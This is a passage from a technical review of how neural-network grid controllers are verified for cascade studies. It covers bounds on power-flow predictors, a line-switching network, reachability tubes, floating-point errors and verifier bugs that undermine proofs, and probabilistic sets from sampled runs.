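Running many tools on shared problems gives outsiders a check that developers' own tests do not. It exposes contradictions between tools and produces a public record of unsolved problems. VNN-COMP also penalizes wrong answers, which discourages guessing.

A closed-loop verdict of "verified" shows only that the reachable sets were tight enough for one requirement, which may have had a generous margin. A cascade model needs the width of the sets, because a range that is 5 MW too wide may be harmless on one line but leave the result for the next undecided.

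The teams also prepared for known tasks, which had been the same since 2024. CORA's developers tuned its settings for each task, and JuliaReach's developers chose how finely to split the starting states in each. A modeler who needs a new envelope after every outage would have to rely on automatic settings, and the contest times probably understate how long each computation would take.

Success on these tasks therefore doesn't imply success on a grid with hundreds of state variables. The failures are a better guide, though not a certain one. CartPole has only four state variables, yet no tool has proved the full task. A grid controller with just as many control steps could be easier if its closed loop contracts strongly or its requirement is less strict. None of the current 12 tasks is a power system, and Sasaki and colleagues want future rounds to include harder tasks with larger networks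 and richer plants.

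## What studies on power-grid models found

To trace a learned controller's effect through a cascade, an analyst has to connect its measurements to its commands, the commands to line flows, the flows to line trips, and the trips to the next round of measurements. Researchers have bounded several of these links in power-grid models, but only one or two at a time. Some of these models contain no neural network, and in one the network represents part of the plant.

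### Networks that predict generator settings

Grid operators need generator settings that meet the load at the lowest cost while keeping voltages, line currents and generator outputs within limits. Finding these settings is called the optimal power flow problem. Its AC version is nonlinear and slow to solve, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution from the loads. The network computes one output for each set of loads, and that output does not affect its next input.

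*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) describes how guarantees developed for neural networks that solve optimal power flow problems. In 2020 Venzke, Chatzivasileiadis and two co-authors encoded a network for the simpler DC problem as a mixed-integer program. Solving it gave the network's worst violation of a limit over a region of loads, and that violation fell to zero as the region shrank to a point. The method did not show how to improve the network. In 2022 Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis built the same kind of calculation into training, but their method needed several networks and a computationally heavy optimization at every training step, which made it impractical for large networks. The AC equations add products of variables to the program and often make it intractable.

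Giraud and colleagues used CROWN, the backward linear relaxation, in place of the mixed-integer program. One CROWN pass is fast, and its result has a gradient, so training can reduce a guaranteed upper limit on each violation along with the ordinary prediction error. They compared two designs:

- A power network predicts each generator's power and voltage. A conventional solver then computes the voltages and flows in the rest of the grid.
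- A voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus. Line currents and generator outputs follow from these voltages by a fixed formula.

The conventional solver repeatedly corrects its answer, so linear bounds cannot be propagated through it. The researchers could therefore bound only the generators' settings for the power network, whereas for the voltage network they could bound every quantity that has a limit.

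The voltage network's formulas still needed bounds that CROWN can handle. A voltage has two parts, a and b, and its size is √(a² + b²). During training, the program ignores the signs of the parts and replaces this with the larger part plus 0.414 times the smaller. The result is never below the true size and at most about 8% above it. For parts of 3 and 4, the true size is 5 and the formula gives 5.24.

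Power is the product of voltage and current, and the program bounds this product with planes. The error is at most a quarter of the width of the voltage range times the width of the current range, so halving both widths cuts the maximum error to a quarter. Training therefore starts to penalize voltages and currents after 50 passes through the data, but generator outputs only after 300, when the voltage and current ranges have narrowed.

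The test grids had 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, and the region covered all loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. Every network had three hidden layers of 75 to 100 neurons in the power networks and 100 to 250 in the voltage networks. The largest voltage network had 1,006 inputs, for the active and reactive load at 503 places, and 1,586 outputs.

After training, the researchers used alpha-beta-CROWN to find the smallest limit it could prove for each kind of violation. The verifier gives only yes-or-no answers, so the program repeatedly halves the range of candidate limits. If the verifier runs out of time, the program treats that limit as unproven and tries a higher one. When this happens, the final number is still an upper limit, but it may depend more on the time allowed than on the network. The researchers allowed 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the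 larger ones.

The table shows how far a voltage network's settings can exceed a generator's active power limits. The values are in MW, converted from the study's figures using the usual 100 MVA base for these test grids.

| Grid | Ordinary training: proven limit | Worst-case training: proven limit | Worst-case training: largest violation in 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 6,889 | 73 | 30 |
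| 118 buses | 7,098 | 232 | 148 |
| 300 buses | 17,185 | 1,720 | 370 |
| 793 buses | 382,000 | 466 | 76 |

For each network with worst-case training, the true worst case lies between the values in the last two columns. The proven limit is therefore too high by a factor of at most 1.6 for 118 buses and at most about six for 793 buses.

The proven limit of 382,000 MW is about 29 times the 793-bus grid's nominal load. The same network's largest violation in the tests was 75 MW, so an analyst can learn almost nothing about its behavior from the limit. Worst-case training reduced the proven limit by a factor of about 800 but left the largest violation in the tests almost unchanged. On the 57-bus and 118-bus grids, that violation rose slightly. Giraud and colleagues conclude that their networks learn the set of permitted grid states more precisely. For generator power, their results better fit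 the more modest reading that the networks mainly became easier to bound.

Some of the other bounds are tight enough to use. On the 57-bus grid, the verifier proved that no line exceeds its current limit at any load in the region. On the 793-bus grid, the proven bound on the largest voltage violation fell from 53 to 0.35 times the nominal voltage, which is still far too loose for a grid whose voltages should stay within a few percent of nominal.

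For the power networks, the proven violations of generator limits fell by 45% to 89%. The study's text says at least 55%, but its table shows about 45% for the 57-bus and 300-bus grids. When the researchers narrowed the range of loads, nearly all the power networks' violations dropped close to zero. The voltage networks' limits stayed large even for very narrow ranges, which Giraud and colleagues attribute to loose bounds on the nonlinear equations.

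### Which flows the proof covers

A cascade model needs the line flows that would occur in the grid, and neither design fully bounds them. A voltage network's predicted voltages imply a load at every bus that differs somewhat from the actual load. On the 793-bus grid, the active-power mismatch at a single load averaged about 15% after worst-case training and about 10% after ordinary training. The errors mostly cancel across the grid, leaving a total mismatch of 1.3%.

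The real grid has to supply the actual loads, so it would settle at different voltages and flows than the network predicts. The proof for the 57-bus grid therefore rules out overloads in the predicted state, but not in the state the grid would reach with the predicted generator settings. The difference can be large where a line has very low impedance. Giraud and colleagues cite a line with a reactance of 0.0002 per unit, where a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50 per unit.

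The researchers consider the remaining generator violations less serious than violations of line or voltage limits, because an operator can restrict each setting to the generator's allowed range. This corrects the generator violation, but it also changes the power entering the grid and therefore the flows on the lines, so the analyst would need a new bound for those flows.

In a power network, the solver computes the flows for the actual loads, but the analyst has no bound on those flows. Giraud and colleagues plan to look for guaranteed enclosures of the solver's result. Interval methods for power flow are a natural starting point.

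Worst-case training also takes longer, 28 hours instead of 20 for the voltage network on the 793-bus grid. But the trained network produces a full grid state about 60,000 times as fast as a conventional program solves the optimization problem.

### Load shedding caused by a switching network

Chevalier and colleagues come closest to following a neural network's decisions through to damage in the grid. Their network switches lines off. In dry, windy weather, utilities do this to prevent wildfires, and they have to weigh the fire risk against the load they can no longer serve. The study expresses this choice as a score to maximize:

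(1 − α) × (share of load served) − α × (share of fire risk on lines still in service)

The operator chooses α, and a higher value puts more weight on preventing fires. Finding the best set of lines for a 118-bus grid takes more than 15 hours, while an operator has less than a day to decide. The researchers therefore trained networks to predict the solution.

The network's inputs are the active and reactive loads, the fire risks and α. For every line, the network returns a number between 0 and 1, and the line stays on if the number is at least 0.5. The researchers trained four networks for each of three grids, with 14, 24 and 118 buses. Each network has two hidden layers of sigmoid neurons, whose output rises smoothly instead of switching on at zero. The smallest network has 4,370 parameters and the largest 9.64 million.

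Once the network has switched lines off, the control room adjusts the generators to serve as much load as possible. Chevalier and colleagues wanted the largest loss of load that could remain after the best adjustment:

maximum over the network's inputs of (minimum over generator settings of the load shed)

Raising every load to its maximum is not necessarily the worst case, because the network may respond by keeping more lines on.

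The minimum inside the maximum makes the problem awkward to solve, so the researchers used a standard technique called duality to turn the minimum into a maximum. Suppose a city demands d MW and the lines still in service can deliver at most c MW. The least possible shedding is d − c, or zero if c is larger. This equals the largest value of λ(d − c) over all λ between 0 and 1, and the program can combine this maximum with the outer one. If d can reach 125 and c is then 90, the answer is 35 MW, at λ = 1. A search that stops early at λ = 0.6 returns 21 MW, which is still a valid lower limit on the shedding.

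For a whole grid, the method has three steps:

1. Replace the AC equations with a convex relaxation, a simpler set of conditions that every true AC state satisfies. These conditions also allow some impossible states, so serving the load looks at least as easy as it really is.
2. Use duality to turn the problem into a single maximization.
3. Search for a high value by following gradients through the network and the grid conditions together.

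The relaxation can understate the shedding, and the search can stop before it finds the worst inputs. Both errors make the result too low, so the method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the worst case.

Loads could vary by 25% in either direction, and the fire risks and α could each lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The table compares the search with the worst of 100 random inputs, using the full AC equations in both cases. It shows the smallest and the largest network for each grid.

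| Grid | Neurons per layer | Load shed, search | Load shed, random inputs | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 32 | 2.89 | 1.99 | 1.7 |
| 14 buses | 2,048 | 2.35 | 2.05 | 8.8 |
| 24 buses | 32 | 20.79 | 5.78 | 3.1 |
| 24 buses | 2,048 | 18.97 | 7.30 | 7.1 |
| 118 buses | 32 | 28.18 | 23.07 | 8.0 |
| 118 buses | 2,048 | 38.68 | 27.22 | 31.0 |

For all 12 neural networks, the search found 1.1 to 3.6 times as much load shedding as random inputs did. In the worst cases on the 14-bus grid, most active loads were at their upper limits and most reactive loads at their lower limits. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that the network switches off more lines when reactive load is lower.

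The study's tables give no unit for the load shed, but the formula adds up unserved power, so the figures are presumably in units of 100 MW. If so, 38.68 would be about 3,870 MW. According to Giraud and colleagues, the 118-bus grid has a nominal load of 4,242 MW, which could rise to about 5,300 MW in this test. The network could then cut off at least 73% of the load.

This is not necessarily the size of the network's mistake, because with α at 0.75, fire risk counts three times as much as served load, and the best possible decision may also leave many customers without power. The results do not separate prediction errors from the priority the operator chose. Separating them would require solving the original problem for the same inputs, which takes more than 15 hours on the largest grid.

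### How tight the shedding figures are

For the inputs that the search found, Chevalier and colleagues calculated load shedding with both the relaxed equations and the full AC equations, and the results differed by at most about 3%. Nobody knows how much worse the shedding could be for other inputs.

One reason to expect worse inputs is that the search treats lines as partly on. If the network returns 0.7 for a line, the search counts the line as 70% in service, although in practice it would stay fully on. For the smallest network on the 118-bus grid, the shedding was 10.45 with partial lines and 28.18 after the researchers rounded every line to on or off. The search was therefore maximizing a quantity quite different from the shedding that occurs when each line is fully on or off.

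The random inputs may also be too mild. On the 118-bus grid, the largest networks sometimes switched off so many lines that the calculation of generator settings had no solution. The researchers regarded this as an artifact of their model formulation and drew new inputs, so they may have discarded some of the most damaging cases. A cascade study needs a model that can represent grid collapse, since that is one of the outcomes of interest.

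Chevalier and colleagues plan to compute an upper limit by adding linear relaxations of the neural network. These would cover every switching decision the network could make, but the relaxed AC equations would still understate the shedding, so the result would not be a valid upper limit. The analyst would also need generator settings that are certain to work under the full equations, perhaps from a fixed rule, and would then count the load those settings leave unserved.

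In such a calculation, the network contributes an envelope of switching decisions. A sigmoid neuron returns 0.5 exactly when its weighted sum z is zero, so the verifier only has to determine the sign of z for each line. The line stays on if z is positive throughout the region and is off if z is always negative. If the computed range includes zero, the line's status is undecided, and the simulation has to branch as it does for an undecided trip.

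The study also does not model cascading failures. It assumes the control room always finds the best generator settings that keep every remaining line within its limit, so none of those lines trips. If the generators could not adjust in time, lines could overload and trip, and the loss might be much greater. The calculation ends after one decision, so the neural network never receives measurements from the grid it has altered.

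### A learned model of part of the plant

*Neuro-Reachability of Networked Microgrids* (Zhou and Zhang, 2021) follows a grid through time, but uses its neural network to model part of the grid rather than control it. The study covers four connected microgrids and treats the equations of one as unknown. The neural network learned that microgrid's behavior from measurements. Given the present currents and control signals, it outputs how fast the microgrid's own currents and signals are changing. The controllers in all four microgrids are conventional.

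The program trains the network by adding up the network's predicted rates of change over time, comparing the result with the recorded measurements, and adjusting the weights. The training data contained only small fluctuations in the power sources, but in tests the network also reproduced short circuits and open circuits. That is encouraging for a method meant for emergencies, though the evidence consists of plots from one system.

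The program then combines the learned equations with the known ones and computes reachable sets by linearizing them at each time step, much as Althoff's method does. The sets are intersections of several zonotopes. Each power source's output can vary by 20%.

Zhou and Zhang's network models a real microgrid rather than controlling it, so even exact bounds on the network might not contain what the microgrid does. They therefore add an error range to the predicted rates of change, using a linear program to choose the smallest range for which the computed sets contain all the recorded measurements. In the simplest case, if the recorded rates for one current differed from the predictions by between −0.2 and 0.3 amperes per second, they would add that range at every step. If a later fault produced a difference of 0.5, the real current could leave the computed set.

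The result is therefore sound for the learned model plus its error range, but not for the microgrid itself. More recordings would make the range more reliable, but would not guarantee it.

In the plots, the reachable sets based on the learned model closely enclosed those computed from the true equations, both in normal operation and during a short circuit. Zhou and Zhang don't report how much larger the learned model's sets were, the size of the network, or the running time. The method could still help a cascade modeler who has to include equipment whose owner won't disclose its design.

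### Fast tubes for a 39-bus grid

Ajeyemi and colleagues compute their fast tubes from a linear model without a neural network. Their 39-bus grid has 46 branches and ten generating units. Five are conventional generators, four are grid-forming inverters, which set their own frequency, and one is a grid-following inverter, which measures the grid's frequency and adjusts to it. The model holds every voltage fixed, as DC cascade models do.

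In one test, the load rises by 180 to 220 MW at one bus and by 135 to 165 MW at another, both after 0.25 seconds. The tube covers six seconds and took 0.0956 seconds to compute. For comparison, the researchers simulated 30 combinations of increases drawn from these ranges with a much more detailed model, which took 384 seconds in total.

Computing the tube was thus about 4,000 times as fast as running the 30 simulations, but most of that gain comes from using a simpler model. Simulating the same 30 cases with the linear model took 0.38 seconds. A tube therefore takes only about as long to compute as seven or eight linear simulations, and it covers every load in the ranges.

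The detailed simulations stayed inside the tube except for the frequency of the grid-following inverter, which left it for about 0.1 seconds just after the loads changed. The linear model computes that frequency directly from the frequencies of the other units and omits the circuit with which the inverter measures the grid. That circuit takes a moment to respond, and the model's formula was wrong during the delay. A line can tolerate an overload that short, but an equally short frequency deviation might set off a protective device that reacts to rapid changes in frequency. The researchers don't report the tube's width relative to the spread of the simulations.

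Part of the method depends on how the loads behave after they change. For each oscillating pattern in the grid's motion, the program computes a disc with the radius

r(t) = r(0)e^(−at) + (w/a)(1 − e^(−at))

where a is the rate at which the oscillation dies out and w is the strongest push from the uncertain inputs. This is the continuous version of the error recursion with a factor below 1, and the radius approaches w/a. It allows the inputs to change at any moment within their ranges, including in time with the oscillation.

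In the tests, however, each load jumped once and then stayed at its new, unknown value. The grid then settles toward a resting point that depends only on that value. The program uses this fact to compute a second tube and keeps only the overlap of the two.

The difference can be large. Suppose a pattern starts at rest, decays at a rate of 0.2 per second and oscillates at 2 radians per second. After six seconds, the disc has a radius of 3.5w if the input can change at any moment, while the state is at most 0.65w from where it started if the input is constant but unknown.

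A learned controller changes its commands constantly, so the narrower tube would be unsound for it. Because the model is linear, an analyst could bound the effect of the loads with the narrower tube and the effect of the controller's envelope with the wider disc, then add the two. The combined tube would probably be wider than those in the study, even for a small battery, if the controller's commands could reinforce an oscillation.

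The tests included changes in load but no line outages, which would change the equations themselves. The method seems fast enough to cover outages too. The grid's 46 branches allow 1,035 double outages, and computing their tubes at 0.0956 seconds each would take less than two minutes, if rebuilding the model for each outage adds little time.

### Computing one number instead of a set

General-purpose tools can fail even on linear grid models. *Beyond Binary Controllability* reports that CORA took 13.5 seconds on a 9-bus model with a 10-second horizon, and that the same calculation failed on 39- and 200-bus models. The 9-bus model had only 12 dynamic state variables, but its final zonotopes had between 6,865 and 34,057 generators. These results are for one accuracy setting, and other settings might do better.

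That study's alternative is to compute only the number the analyst needs. For a linear model with limited inputs, a fairly simple formula gives the largest possible value of any weighted sum of state variables. At each moment, the program sets every input to whichever end of its range raises the sum more, then adds up the effects over time. The researchers used this to measure how far a desired grid state lies outside the set that the controls can reach in 10 seconds. The calculation took a standard solver about 0.8 seconds on the 9-bus model and 0.7 seconds on the 39-bus model. On the 9-bus model, CORA's enclosing sets gave distances 1.5% to 8.8% smaller.

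The models contain no neural network, but the same formula would suit a cascade study. In a linear model, the flow on a line is a weighted sum of state variables. An analyst could therefore use a controller's range of orders as the input limits and compute the highest flow on that line at a given time. Apart from numerical error, the result would be the exact maximum over all sequences of orders within the range. But a fixed range would still ignore how the orders depend on the state.

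### Links between controller and cascade

The table shows which part of the chain each study covers.

| Study | Largest grid | Neural network | What the calculation connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraud and colleagues | 793 buses | Predicts generator settings or voltages | Loads to settings, and to the flows that the predicted voltages imply |
| Chevalier and colleagues | 118 buses | Switches lines | Loads and fire risks to switching, and to a lower limit on the worst load shedding |
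| Zhou and Zhang | 4 microgrids | Replaces one microgrid's equations | Uncertain generation to frequency and voltage over time |
| Ajeyemi and colleagues | 39 buses | None | Uncertain loads to frequency and power over six seconds |
| *Beyond Binary Controllability* | 200 buses | None | Limited control actions to the grid's state after 10 seconds |

None of these studies models how a trip affects the next round's measurements. The neural networks that predict settings or switch lines decide only once, so they never react to the results. The studies that follow a grid through time include feedback, but it comes from conventional controllers. The shipboard microgrid study includes a neural controller but doesn't model successive outages.

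Anyone combining these methods would also face a large difference in speed. Giraud and colleagues allowed 100 seconds per search for their smaller grids. At that rate, one search for each of the 39-bus grid's 1,035 double outages would take about 29 hours for one quantity in one round, compared with less than two minutes for the tubes.

A table of cells could not replace these searches either, because even the network for the 57-bus grid has 84 inputs. A battery controller that reads only four or five measurements would be a much easier first case.

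## When the real controller can leave its envelope

A proved envelope contains every output of a mathematical network. The orders that reach a real battery come from a chip that rounds its numbers, acts on imperfect readings and controls a grid that differs from the model. An order can therefore fall outside an envelope even if the proof behind it is correct. For the envelope to hold in practice:

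- the deployed controller must match the network that the verifier analyzed
- the verifier's own program must not contain errors that affect the result
- the state must lie in the region that the proof covers
- the measurements must lie within their assumed error
- the model must cover everything the plant can do

Each of these conditions can fail, and most of the remedies make the computed sets wider.

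### Rounding errors

Controllers often compute in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. The chip rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Subtracting first gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs where such errors overturn a proof. They trained one network to recognize handwritten digits and another to recognize small photographs. They then used MIPVerify, a verifier based on the mixed-integer encoding, to prove that no small change to an image's pixels alters the network's answer. For each image, their search did the following:

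1. Darken the image until the verifier can only just complete the proof.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the answer.
3. Add tiny random changes to that image, staying within the permitted range, until the software that runs the network gives a different answer.

They tested five standard ways of running the same network on 32 images from each data set. The table shows how many of the 32 proofs the search broke.

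| Implementation | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics chip, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics chip, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics chip, fast "Winograd" method | 7 | 25 |

In total, 82 of 320 attempts succeeded. For a given data set, every row used the same weights, so whether a proof held depended on the software that ran the network.

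These images were deliberately borderline. CROWN's looser bounds certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, so their looseness acted as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard could still break a CROWN proof by designing the network's weights themselves.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how reliable such a margin is. The certifier he tested bounds how fast a network's outputs can change and calculates in exact fractions, so only the network's rounding could cause an error. On three image classifiers, he found false certificates, but only for input changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. A search of the certified test images found none at the much larger changes for which engineers normally certify these networks.

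He then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and canceled its effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search now found counterexamples for 24 of them. After a similar change to a photograph classifier, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

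The same thing could happen to the battery controller whose orders provably lie between 22 and 46 MW. Suppose its last layer adds 1,000,000,000 to the order and then subtracts it again. In single precision, representable numbers of that size are 64 apart, so an order of 31 MW comes out as 0. Line 3 then carries 150 MW and trips, although the proof covers that state. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such constants. In a typical small controller, rounding would probably shift an order by a few kilowatts at most, which matters only when a range ends almost exactly at a line's limit.

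A supplier who wants to deceive the operator is a more serious problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one computing environment and 0.11% in another. The environments differed in numerical precision or in the order of additions, which can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. All ten verifier configurations they tried missed the hidden behavior in two of the networks. In one of those two, the behavior did not appear in any environment they tested, although a permissible order of additions would trigger it.

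### Remedies for rounding

The usual remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This accounts for rounding error in the verifier's own calculation and barely widens the bounds, but Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds do not necessarily cover the deployed network. Interval bounds do cover it if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of additions as the controller. This condition is easier to meet for a small controller that always runs the same code on the same chip. If the order can vary, the bounds must allow for the worst order, which the researchers suspect is NP-hard to find.

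Alternatively, the analyst can keep the proof for exact arithmetic and add a separate bound on how far rounding can move the output anywhere in the region. Murray does this for networks with ReLU neurons. Most of his networks lost few certificates to the extra margin. The photograph classifier lost more, but measuring its errors in higher precision before deployment recovered most of the lost certificates. By contrast, GPUPoly, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of his networks when they ran in single precision.

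Jia and Rinard suggest designing the controller so that all its implementations return the same numbers. This happens if the controller rounds every intermediate result to a multiple of 0.01 and no implementation errs by as much as 0.005. The verifier can then analyze exactly what runs, but engineers have to train a coarser network. Jia and Rinard warn against the simpler fix of proving a property for a slightly larger region and claiming it for the original one, because nothing guarantees that the added margin is large enough.

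### Controllers that only resemble the analyzed one

The deployed controller can differ from the analyzed network by much more than rounding error. Engineers may compress the network's weights to fit a cheaper chip, or retrain the network after the proof. The analyzed network may also be only an imitation of the real controller, as in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*.

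The analyst then needs a limit on the gap between the two controllers at every state. Comparing them at sampled states is not enough by itself, but the analyst can calculate a limit by also using a bound on how fast each controller's output changes with the state. Suppose the samples are 0.01 apart, the largest gap at any sample is 0.02, and neither controller's output changes by more than 5 per unit of state. Every state is within 0.005 of a sample, so each output can change by at most 0.025 over that distance. The gap can therefore grow by at most 0.05, to 0.07.

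The error recursion adds this gap at every step. In the battery-charge example, where each step halves the radius and adds 0.1, an extra 0.07 per step raises the settled radius from 0.2 to 0.34.

### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs and may contain bugs. Researchers usually catch a false proof because another tool finds a counterexample. If no tool can find one, the false proof looks valid. In the 2023 verification contest, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every problem in one set, and no competitor could refute them. The organizers later found the proofs unsound.

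In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by building problems with known counterexamples. They trained each network to give a wrong answer at a few chosen inputs and correct answers nearby. They then ran strong search programs and kept only the counterexamples that these programs missed, which left 206 in 26 networks. They mixed in problems without planted counterexamples so that developers could not assume that every claim was false.

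Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with a particular averaging layer. Both use a software library that was written as if the averaging window always moves by its own width. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of the 30 problems in three networks, and the cause is still unknown.

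None of the verifiers returned a false result on the plain fully connected networks, the type most small controllers use. This is only weak evidence that their proofs are sound, because the verifiers often ran out of time on these problems, and a tool that returns no answer passes the test by default.

The verification contest now includes problems of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues announced in 2025 that every problem in the set had a counterexample, so developers knew that any proof for those problems would be wrong. Ladner and colleagues state only that some of the 2026 problems contain a hidden counterexample. Their set of logical puzzles can expose false counterexamples as well, because half of the puzzles have no solution.

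Judging borderline counterexamples requires a reference computation, so in 2026 the organizers fixed the version of the software that runs the networks. They concede that the reference computation also involves rounding, so the verdict on a borderline case may still depend on how the computation is done.

A modeler can guard against bugs in a verifier by running two and using the smallest range that contains both results. For example, ranges of 22 to 46 MW and 24 to 50 MW give a combined range of 22 to 50 MW, which is sound if either tool is correct. The tools must be independent, and alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT would not have been independent of each other.

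The tool ACT, a 2026 contestant, checks its own bounds by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the outputs with them. A modeler can check an envelope the same way against the deployed controller's orders. A single order of 21 MW would disprove an envelope of 22 to 46 MW, whether the cause was rounding, a bug or a retrained network. Passing this check does not prove the envelope correct, even after a million orders.

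The planted counterexamples show how small a gap can be. In one network with 25 inputs, each of which could vary by 0.5 in either direction, the nearest correctly classified point was on average only 0.00026 from a counterexample. If the wrong answers filled a box of that size, it would occupy about 10⁻⁸² of the region, so random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

### States outside the region

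If a cascade may leave the verified region, the standard reply is to verify a larger one, but this loosens the bounds. In the example with two parallel lines, the lines are certain to hold if the two-neuron controller's output p is at most 1.6. Over the region from −a to 1, where a is at least 1, the best linear relaxation gives an upper limit of

2a/(1 + a)

which is 1 for a = 1, 1.33 for a = 2 and 1.82 for a = 10. The true maximum is always 1. Without splitting, the region can therefore extend down to −4 before the model can no longer tell whether the lines trip.

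The control software can also check whether each set of readings lies in the verified region and switch to a simple fallback rule if it does not. Because readings have errors, it must switch before the true state can reach the border. If the error is up to 2 MW and the region ends at 150 MW, the fallback must start at a reading of 148 MW, so it will sometimes take over when the neural network would have been safe. The cascade model also needs an envelope for the fallback rule.

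### Measurements with larger errors than assumed

Lin and colleagues treat each measurement as the true state plus an error within fixed limits. They argue that this loses no generality, because the analyst can always choose limits wide enough to cover every error that occurs in operation, though wider limits make the bounds more conservative. That is true, but the analyst has to know the largest error in advance.

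The cost is easy to calculate for the battery-charge example. If the controller reads the charge with an error of up to d, its correction is off by up to 0.5d at each step. The radius then follows

r(t+1) = 0.5r(t) + 0.1 + 0.5d

and settles at 0.2 + d. The sets stay inside the starting range of −1 to 1 only if d is at most 0.8. With a larger error, the proof that the charge never leaves this range fails. Lin and colleagues note a similar limit in methods that prove safety with a boundary function, since a suitable function may not exist if the measurement error is large.

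A cascade can also produce sensor errors that no reasonable limit would cover. If a storm cuts the communication link to line 3, the controller may read 0 MW while the line carries 150 MW. Allowing errors of 150 MW on every sensor would make the envelope too wide to be useful. A better method treats failed sensors as separate cases, bounds the controller's output in each, and joins the results. With ten sensors, there are 11 cases if at most one can fail and 56 if up to two can. The envelope then covers readings of zero from failed sensors without allowing every value in between. It still misses failures that the analyst did not list, such as a sensor that keeps repeating an old value.

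### A plant that differs from its model

Models omit some of the physics. The fast tube for the 39-bus grid missed a brief frequency deviation because its linear model left out a measuring circuit, and a proof for continuous feedback may not apply to a controller that holds each command constant between readings. The numbers in a model can also be wrong. A line can carry less on a hot, windless day, and a protective device may trip it earlier than the modeler expects.

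The standard reply is to add an error range to the uncertain quantity. Suppose line 3's limit could be as low as 138 MW instead of exactly 140. With a battery order of 22 to 46 MW, the line carries 127 to 139 MW, so it is no longer certain to hold. With the controller's true range of 26 to 41 MW, the line would carry at most 137 MW and still hold.

Analysts can choose the error range by checking the model against measured data, which is called conformance checking. For each recorded state, they compute the set of next states the model allows and check whether the recorded next state lies inside it. In the battery-charge example, the model allows a next charge of half the current charge, plus or minus 0.1.

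| Recorded charge | Next charge allowed by the model | Recorded next charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.47 | Inside |
| −0.4 | −0.3 to −0.1 | −0.22 | Inside |
| 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.18 | Outside |

The third record proves the model is incomplete. Widening the error from 0.1 to 0.12 makes all three records fit and raises the settled radius from 0.2 to 0.24. Zhou and Zhang use this kind of check on their learned microgrid model, enlarging its error range until the computed sets contain the recordings.

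The largest deviation in the data determines the range. If one recorded value had been 0.7 instead of 0.18, the error would have to be 0.4 and the radius would settle at 0.8. The analyst would have to decide whether that value was a sensor fault or real behavior, because including a fault makes the sets needlessly wide and discarding real behavior makes them unsound. Conformance checking also covers only recorded conditions, and grids have few recordings of cascades.

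### Sets computed from sampled runs

An analyst can also give up certainty and compute a set that contains the system's behavior with a stated probability. One common method is conformal prediction, which needs neither the network's weights nor the plant's equations:

1. Choose how to draw random scenarios, and run the controller in n of them.
2. Give each run a score. For a battery, this might be the largest difference in MW between its order and a prediction made without using these runs.
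3. Choose an acceptable chance of error α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. The set contains every order within that score of the prediction.

If S is the score of a new run and S₍ₖ₎ is the chosen score, the guarantee is

P(S ≤ S₍ₖ₎) ≥ 1 − α

If the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, then the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of being among the lowest k is therefore at least k/(n + 1).

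Suppose the analyst simulates 19 storms and accepts a 10% chance of error. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the set's half-width is the 18th-smallest score, which is the second largest. If the three largest scores are 4.2, 4.8 and 6.1 MW, the set extends 4.8 MW either side of the prediction. For a predicted order of 31 MW, this is 26.2 to 35.8 MW. Across that range, Line 3 would carry at most 136.9 MW, so it holds with a probability of at least 90%.

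This 90% is an average over all possible sets of 19 storms. For the particular set drawn, there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%. With 999 runs, the coverage would usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

The main argument for these sets is that the number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network or the grid. For 99% coverage, 99 runs are enough. The sets can also be far tighter than proved ones. For one network on the 793-bus grid, the largest generator violation in 5,000 tests was about 1/5,000 of the proved limit. If those tests were independent random draws, a new draw from the same distribution would exceed that violation with a probability of at most 1 in 5,001. Runs on the actual equipment also include its rounding errors, sensor noise and unmodeled physics, so the analyst doesn't have to make assumptions about them.

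But the probability does not bound the worst case. A network that gives wrong answers in a tiny region of its input space would pass, and the probability would still be correct.

### Why a cascade strains the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the sampled ones, and it applies to runs on average, not to each type of run. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 sampled runs are ordinary, with scores below 5 MW, and the other 20 involve double outages, with scores around 30 MW. A 95% set uses the 951st smallest score, which is below 5 MW. The set meets its guarantee but covers none of the double outages.

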